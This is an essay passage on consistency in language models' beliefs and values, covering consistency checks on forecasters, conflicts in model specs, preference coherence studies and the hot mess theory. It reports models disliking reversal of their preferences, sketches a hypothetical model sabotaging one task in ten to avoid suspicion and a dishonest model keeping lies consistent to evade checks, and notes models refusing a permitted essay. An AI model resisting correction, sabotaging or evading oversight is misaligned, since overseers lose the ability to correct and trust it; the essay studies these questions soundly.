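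GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts were likewise much more consistent with each other when all the questions were in one prompt. The causes may be quite different in people and models, and corrections last differently too. Someone who realises that whales must have hair will probably remember it, but a language model starts its next conversation with the same weights. Unless it has a memory or its developers retrain it, it will have to detect the same contradiction each time.

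### Do all truths fit together?

According to these arguments, inconsistency is excusable because believers make mistakes and have limited time. A more radical argument is that some truths may be inconsistent with each other.

The opposite view gives a reason for optimism about language models. In an interview for The Ezra Klein Show's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that a model can become more accurate than its training text because there is a "relatively simple web of truth" in the world, while lies are disconnected from it. He gave the example of arithmetic. People make plenty of mistakes when they add numbers online, but learning how to add is simpler than learning to be right 90 per cent of the time and wrong the other 10. Amodei said that Claude 3 Opus, before post-training, could add 20-digit numbers with about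 99.9 per cent accuracy.

Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, sets out the best case for this idea before arguing that it has limits. Connected truths are partly redundant, so a reasoner can recover a missing one from the others. In an example he borrows from Nicholas Rescher, a noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single x. If we know that the x is not in the top row, the bottom row or the middle square of the right-hand column, we can infer that it isn't in the right-hand column at all. Connected truths also help expose errors. Several witnesses can agree on a false story, but a detective who keeps investigating is likely to find some fact that doesn't fit it.

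Connections between beliefs can also spread errors. From "Paris is in France" it follows that "Paris is in France or copper does not conduct electricity". If someone still believes the second claim when they are later persuaded that Paris is not in France, they will have to conclude that copper does not conduct electricity. Queloz traces this observation to the medieval philosopher Walter Burley. The mistake is to keep the "or" claim after losing the only reason for it. A truth maintenance system would prevent this.

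Arithmetic is also an unusually favourable example, because one short method gives every answer. An obscure composer's date of birth, by contrast, can't be worked out from other knowledge. Queloz adds that current training rewards consistent answers more than it rewards using consistency to find the right answer. A model could learn to avoid contradicting itself within a reply without ever checking a doubtful claim against the rest of what it has learned.

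His main objection concerns values. Value pluralists, such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, hold that there are many distinct values, that some of them conflict, and that there is no common unit for weighing them. Truthfulness can conflict with kindness, and security with privacy. Two conflicting factual beliefs can't both be right, but a person whose values conflict may have made no mistake and just face a hard choice. The value that loses still counts. Otherwise it would make little sense for people to feel regret about it, apologise or offer compensation. If pluralists are right, a model can't fill the gaps in its moral knowledge by working out what would fit with its other values, and filtering its values for consistency could remove real ones.

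Many philosophers reject this view. Utilitarians treat every value as a form of one thing, usually well-being or the satisfaction of preferences, so any conflict has an answer in principle. Kantians hold that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so if two duties conflict, one of them only seemed to be a duty. The psychologist Joshua Greene favours utilitarianism for machines partly because he thinks people must make their values clear and consistent before building them in.

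Queloz is right that values may not form a system, but this doesn't mean a model's moral beliefs must contradict each other. Suppose Ann has promised to attend two weddings that turn out to be on the same day. She ought to go to the first, she ought to go to the second, and she can't go to both. These three claims are contradictory only if we also assume that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that nobody ought to do what they cannot. Williams accepted the conflict between the two obligations and rejected the first principle. His solution closely resembles the answer to the preface paradox, according to which believing each of two claims does not always justify believing them together.

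The fish example can be treated the same way. P→W makes pain decisive, so if fish feel pain, sport fishing is wrong. A pluralist might instead say that pain counts against fishing and the angler's enjoyment counts for it. These claims are consistent, but they don't settle whether to go fishing. Queloz thinks the person who has to act must make that judgement, and a model can only advise. A model can still contradict itself when it advises. If it told one angler that a trip was wrong and another that the same trip was fine, it would need to point to a relevant difference between them, such as what matters most to each.

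### What to ask of a reasoner with limited time

Replacing beliefs with probabilities doesn't remove the problem of limited time, because coherent probabilities are also very hard to calculate. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a typical requirement: if one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. It follows that every mathematical theorem must have probability 1, including those nobody has proved yet.

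A weaker requirement than full consistency is that a reasoner's probabilities eventually become coherent. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) explains that this is too weak because it places no limit on how bad the probabilities are at any particular time. A reasoner asked what a long computation will produce could give absurd answers until it had run the computation, and still become coherent in the end.

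*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, sets a stricter standard using an imaginary market. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every claim, which is the probability it assigns to that claim. Traders buy and sell shares in the claims at these prices, and a share pays 1 if its claim is true. A separate program slowly proves theorems. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

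This means that every price eventually settles down. If the price of some claim kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one for ever. It also means that the final prices are coherent. If the price of a theorem stayed at 0.9, a trader could make about 0.1 every day by buying it.

A logical inductor has to be right in the end, but it also learns patterns before it has proofs. It can learn to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that some very distant digit of π is a 7, long before it could calculate the digit, as long as no fast strategy predicts those digits better. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that meets the standard, but it is far too slow to use. The theorems also don't guarantee coherence on any particular day, but they show that a limited reasoner can have a precise standard to meet without being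 consistent about everything.

A logical inductor can lose only a limited amount of money to any simple strategy. Language models don't meet this standard. Andrews and Sarkar used an ordinary calculation to find guaranteed profits from betting against language models' forecasts. A model with fixed weights will keep making similar mistakes, however many people profit from them.

### Standards that survive

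The preface paradox excuses large contradictions, but not small ones. The limit on average support for k inconsistent claims, (k − 1)/k, applies to one believer's probabilities as well as to votes. A coherent believer with a degree of belief of at least t in every one of them therefore needs

k ≥ 1/(1 − t).

If every claim in a contradictory set has a probability of at least 95 per cent, the set must contain at least 20 claims, and at 99.9 per cent it must contain at least 1,000. The fish claims P, P→W and ¬W form a contradictory set of only three, so a model can't reasonably be more than two-thirds confident in all three. It could still be unable to identify which one to reject, but it should express some doubt about at least one.

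Once a model sees a contradiction, it should also give up a claim, lower its confidence or say that it can't yet resolve the conflict. If it can't resolve the conflict, it should stop using the disputed claims as premises, because it could use them to argue for either answer. This demand seems reasonable, since most of the people in the Princeton experiments who changed their inconsistent answers after seeing them together moved towards consistency.

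A model should sometimes look for contradictions rather than wait for them to appear. An assistant that recommends a dose of a medicine should check whether its advice conflicts with what it would say about the patient's other medicines, because the patient may not know to ask about them. Most questions about whales don't justify the same effort. How much a model should check depends on what someone will do with the answer and how much harm a mistake would cause.

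On questions of value, a model's verdicts should be consistent, but the considerations behind them can conflict. A model may treat honesty as a reason to tell a friend an unwelcome truth and kindness as a reason not to. It may also find the choice too close to call. But its advice shouldn't reverse from one conversation to the next because the user phrased the question differently.

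## What would a consistent worldview change for AI safety?

Supervising an AI system is harder when nobody can check its answers. A forecast for 2035 can't be checked until then, and no person can reliably judge the moves of a program that plays chess better than any human. A supervisor can still ask several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent.

### Checking answers that nobody can grade

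*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general method. If a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, it should give the team at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives only 40 per cent for the group stage, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. The supervisor can see this without knowing anything about football, but the check doesn't show which forecast to correct.

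They first tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning, so it shouldn't change Leela's score. Across 200,000 positions, the score changed by more than 0.05 in 20 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move, then gave Black no chance after that move.

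Language models did much worse. The probabilities GPT-4 forecast for an event and its negation should add up to 1, but they were off by more than 0.2 in 11 per cent of cases. On Bayes' rule, 59 per cent of its answers were similarly far off. Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering cut the negation failures to 3 per cent. But failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent, and failures on Bayes' rule did not fall.

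Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten checks with a common unit, the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. In their imaginary market, moving a claim's price from a to b earns ln(b/a) if the claim is true and ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) if it is false, and a negative result is a loss. The trader's best choice is to move the two prices to 0.4495 and 0.5505, which add up to 1. If the event happens, the trader earns

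ln(0.4495/0.5) + ln(0.4495/0.4) ≈ 0.01.

If it doesn't happen, the trader earns

ln(0.5505/0.5) + ln(0.5505/0.6) ≈ 0.01.

Paleka and colleagues set the threshold for failure at a guaranteed profit of 0.01. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 0.1 away from adding up to 1, but they would give the trader about 0.057, because this market penalises errors more heavily near certainty. On questions from forecasting sites, o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58 per cent of the negation checks.

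Some checks also indicated how accurate a forecaster was. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. Forecasters that broke the rule for conditional probabilities more badly also had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. The negation check was a poor indicator of accuracy, with a correlation of −0.36 on the news questions. The study covered few forecasters, and the link may exist partly because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

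### What passing a check leaves open

A forecaster that answers "50 per cent" to everything passes several of the ten checks. To make GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more consistent, Paleka and colleagues replaced them with the trader's prices. The new forecasts did better on the checks used to adjust them, but they weren't reliably more accurate and didn't reliably do better on other checks. Training a model to pass such checks could therefore make the checks less informative without improving its forecasts.

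Honesty is harder to establish than accuracy. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might expose lies, assuming that consistent answers are easier to give when they are true. That assumption seems reasonable for a model that answers in separate conversations and can't look back at what it said. But a model that can work out what follows from its beliefs can also work out what follows from a lie, and adjust its other answers to match. The better a model is at keeping its claims consistent, the less a supervisor can infer about its honesty from finding no contradictions.

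Consistency would still help supervisors in another way, by connecting claims they can't check to claims they can. If a model's forecast for 2035 commits it to a forecast for next month, supervisors can test the second and learn something about the first. With an inconsistent model, success on the short-term question would be little evidence about the long-term one. To stay consistent, a dishonest model would have to either risk some falsehoods that supervisors could check or choose lies with few checkable consequences.

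### Conflicts in the developers' own rules

Supervisors also want to know which values will guide a model's actions. Some developers write long documents describing how their models should behave and use them in training. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when two rules conflict, human raters and training algorithms have a lot of discretion over which answer to reward.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in OpenAI's Model Spec. They took pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "task adherence" and "business optimization", and had language models write requests that made it hard to respect both. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. Twelve models from four developers answered more than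 300,000 requests. For each request, the researchers scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value, and measured how much the models disagreed.

They then had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether the answers of five OpenAI models, including o3 itself, complied with the Model Spec. A majority of the judges found that all five models failed on 0.7 per cent of the requests on which the models disagreed least and 9.7 per cent of those on which they disagreed most. If five very different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could satisfy them. For example, a request for risky information might come from a legitimate researcher. Refusing would violate the rule to "assume best intentions", but answering could violate a safety rule.

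The 9.7 per cent figure is a rough guide to where rules conflict, not a count of contradictions. It rises to 49.4 per cent if one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, and pairs of judges agreed only 68 to 77 per cent of the time. Models can also all make the same mistake. The five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although they were supposed to present views from any part of the opinion spectrum under the Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues see a tension between that rule and the one on factual accuracy, but the models may just have been too cautious.

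A developer can reply that conflicting rules are harmless if it is clear which one takes priority. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) explains that each section of the Model Spec has one of five levels of authority, from "root" at the top to "guideline" at the bottom, and that higher-level rules override lower-level ones. This works well when the conflicting rules are on different levels and both clearly apply. But in the researcher example, the Model Spec did not list the risk among its restrictions, so the model would first have to decide whether a safety rule applied.

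Someone could also read the rules as considerations to weigh, as value pluralists do with truthfulness and kindness. The Model Spec would then contain fewer contradictions, but supervisors would still have to find out how a model weighs them. Zhang's group found that models from different developers weigh considerations differently. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency.

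### Coherent preferences

Consistent beliefs are different from coherent preferences. Preferences are coherent if they fit a single ranking, which rules out cycles such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A model could have consistent beliefs about fish and fishing without preferring any outcome to another. It could also rank outcomes coherently while holding contradictory beliefs about how to achieve them.

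When outcomes are uncertain, a model's choices depend on both its beliefs and its preferences. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the model prefers. The value of a gamble is its expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. If fishing for an hour has a 30 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10 and otherwise produces one worth 0, its expected utility is 3. A model whose probabilities are incoherent can make choices that guarantee a loss, even if its ranking of the outcomes is perfectly consistent. So a model needs coherent degrees of belief to choose coherently under uncertainty, but they don't determine which outcomes it will prefer.

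In February 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked about each pair in both orders and fitted a utility with mean μ and variance σ² to every outcome. The probability of choosing x over y is then

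Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of trios formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices. The larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility, including when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

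Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika's group calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. But the models had to choose one option or the other. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of lives on GPT-4o with an added neutral answer, which the model consistently chose. Removing the neutral answer brought back a ranking of countries.

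Forced choice is a standard method in economics, and an indifferent model should choose each option about equally often. GPT-4o did not, so it had some leaning. That leaning may matter only when the model can't treat the options equally, such as when an agent has to allocate the last ambulance, and not when an assistant writes an essay on foreign aid and can give each option equal treatment.

Coherence can also disappear when questions ask for amounts. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had models estimate what a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a chair, they should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the chair for the lamp. The models' estimates did not fit a single utility function. But the models were judging another person's preferences, so these results don't directly contradict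 those about the models' own choices.

A coherent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven newer models had coherent preferences. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. The researchers then told the models that they were competing to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports or translations, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. The models had ranked some of these outcomes highly and others low.

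Three judge models compared 8,400 pairs of texts without seeing what the sponsor had offered. Ignoring ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The writing models could have done better, because their texts won 77 per cent of the time when they were simply urged to make an effort. When the prize was funding for something generally harmful, their texts won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with texts written without a sponsor. So consequences affected the models' work in extreme cases, but the ranking from the forced choices did not predict this effect. The experiment measured writing quality, and preferences might have more influence on an agent that chooses its own tasks.

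### Which value gives way?

GPT-4o's answers about human lives also show why repairing a contradiction could be risky. Suppose a model affirms that all lives are equally valuable but would give up ten American lives to save one Japanese life. It could become consistent by abandoning either the ranking or the principle of equality, and, as with the fish claims, logic alone doesn't determine which. Betz and Richardson's simulated models moved further from their starting views when those views were less consistent. A developer who tested a model's values before making them consistent would therefore need to test them again afterwards.

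Reflection can also improve values. Many people have given up a prejudice after noticing that it conflicted with a principle they already held, and defenders of reflective equilibrium recommend that kind of adjustment. For a model, the outcome depends on which values it holds most firmly at the start, and developers can try to influence those. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations not covered in training.

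A model with settled values may object to such changes. In another experiment, Mazeika's group took pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked and described a future in which its preference was reversed. In larger models, the stronger the original preference, the more the model tended to dislike the reversal. This is expected of coherent preferences, because a future self with opposite values would work against what the model values now. A model that also valued human correction could accept the changes, but that value would have to outweigh the others when they conflicted.

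Mazeika's group say their results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values. A model that rates a described future poorly may not act to prevent it, and Zhou and Ackerman's experiment gives reason to doubt that such preferences have much effect on behavior. Reflection within one conversation also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the danger is greater when developers train a model on its own conclusions or give it a lasting memory.

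### Coherent goals or a hot mess?

A long-standing fear is that a very capable AI will consistently pursue the wrong goal, perhaps seizing power because power is useful for almost any goal. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein countered that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, so AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal. In his survey, one group of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. The entities judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent.

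The survey measured impressions, and simple things may seem coherent only because their behaviour is easy to describe. A commenter on the post noted that Sohl-Dickstein placed a thermostat among extremely coherent but unintelligent things in one of his graphs. A thermostat has a single aim and can do almost nothing else, so we can infer little from it about what a highly capable system with several aims would do.

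Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the theory on language models by dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers 7 half the time and 9 the other half. Its average is 8, so bias² is 4, variance is 1 and the total error is 5. The researchers call the share due to variance "error-incoherence", which here is 1/5, or 20 per cent. A model that answered 8 and 12 equally often would average 10, so its error-incoherence would be 100 per cent.

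The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula for probabilities. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. When the researchers split attempts at the same question by length, the longer half was more incoherent although about equally accurate, so the rise was not only because hard questions take longer.

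The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced variance, as expected, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its actions and try again.

Anthropic's post about the "Hot Mess" paper says that failures on harder tasks become "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment". *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, by the blogger RobertM, objects that this confuses the technical meaning of "incoherence" with the ordinary one. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the paper's measure of incoherence combines failures with different causes and remedies. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments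 don't establish the conclusion.

The arithmetic supports some of this criticism. Suppose a model deliberately sabotages one task in ten, chosen at random to avoid suspicion. If success counts as 0 and failure as 1, its average is 0.1, so bias² is 0.01 and variance is 0.09. Its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 90 per cent, although every failure serves a goal. Error-incoherence can also rise while a model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, error-incoherence rises from 40 to 67 per cent even though variance has halved.

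The measure is also a poor guide to whether a model's beliefs are consistent. A model that gave the same answers every time would have no variance, but those answers could still contradict each other, as GPT-OSS-120B's nearly fixed forecasts did. Hägele's group also acknowledge that their tasks had well-defined right answers. They would expect bias to dominate as a model became more capable if developers trained it towards a badly chosen objective.

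Capable systems could be dangerous even if they remain incoherent "hot messes". According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein estimates a system's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 30 per cent of it coherently would have an effective capability of 3, compared with 2.4 for a system with a capability of 4 that applies 60 per cent. More consistent beliefs would probably raise the coherent share, because a model that detected conflicts between its plans and its knowledge would waste less effort. That would make it better at pursuing any goal, good or bad.
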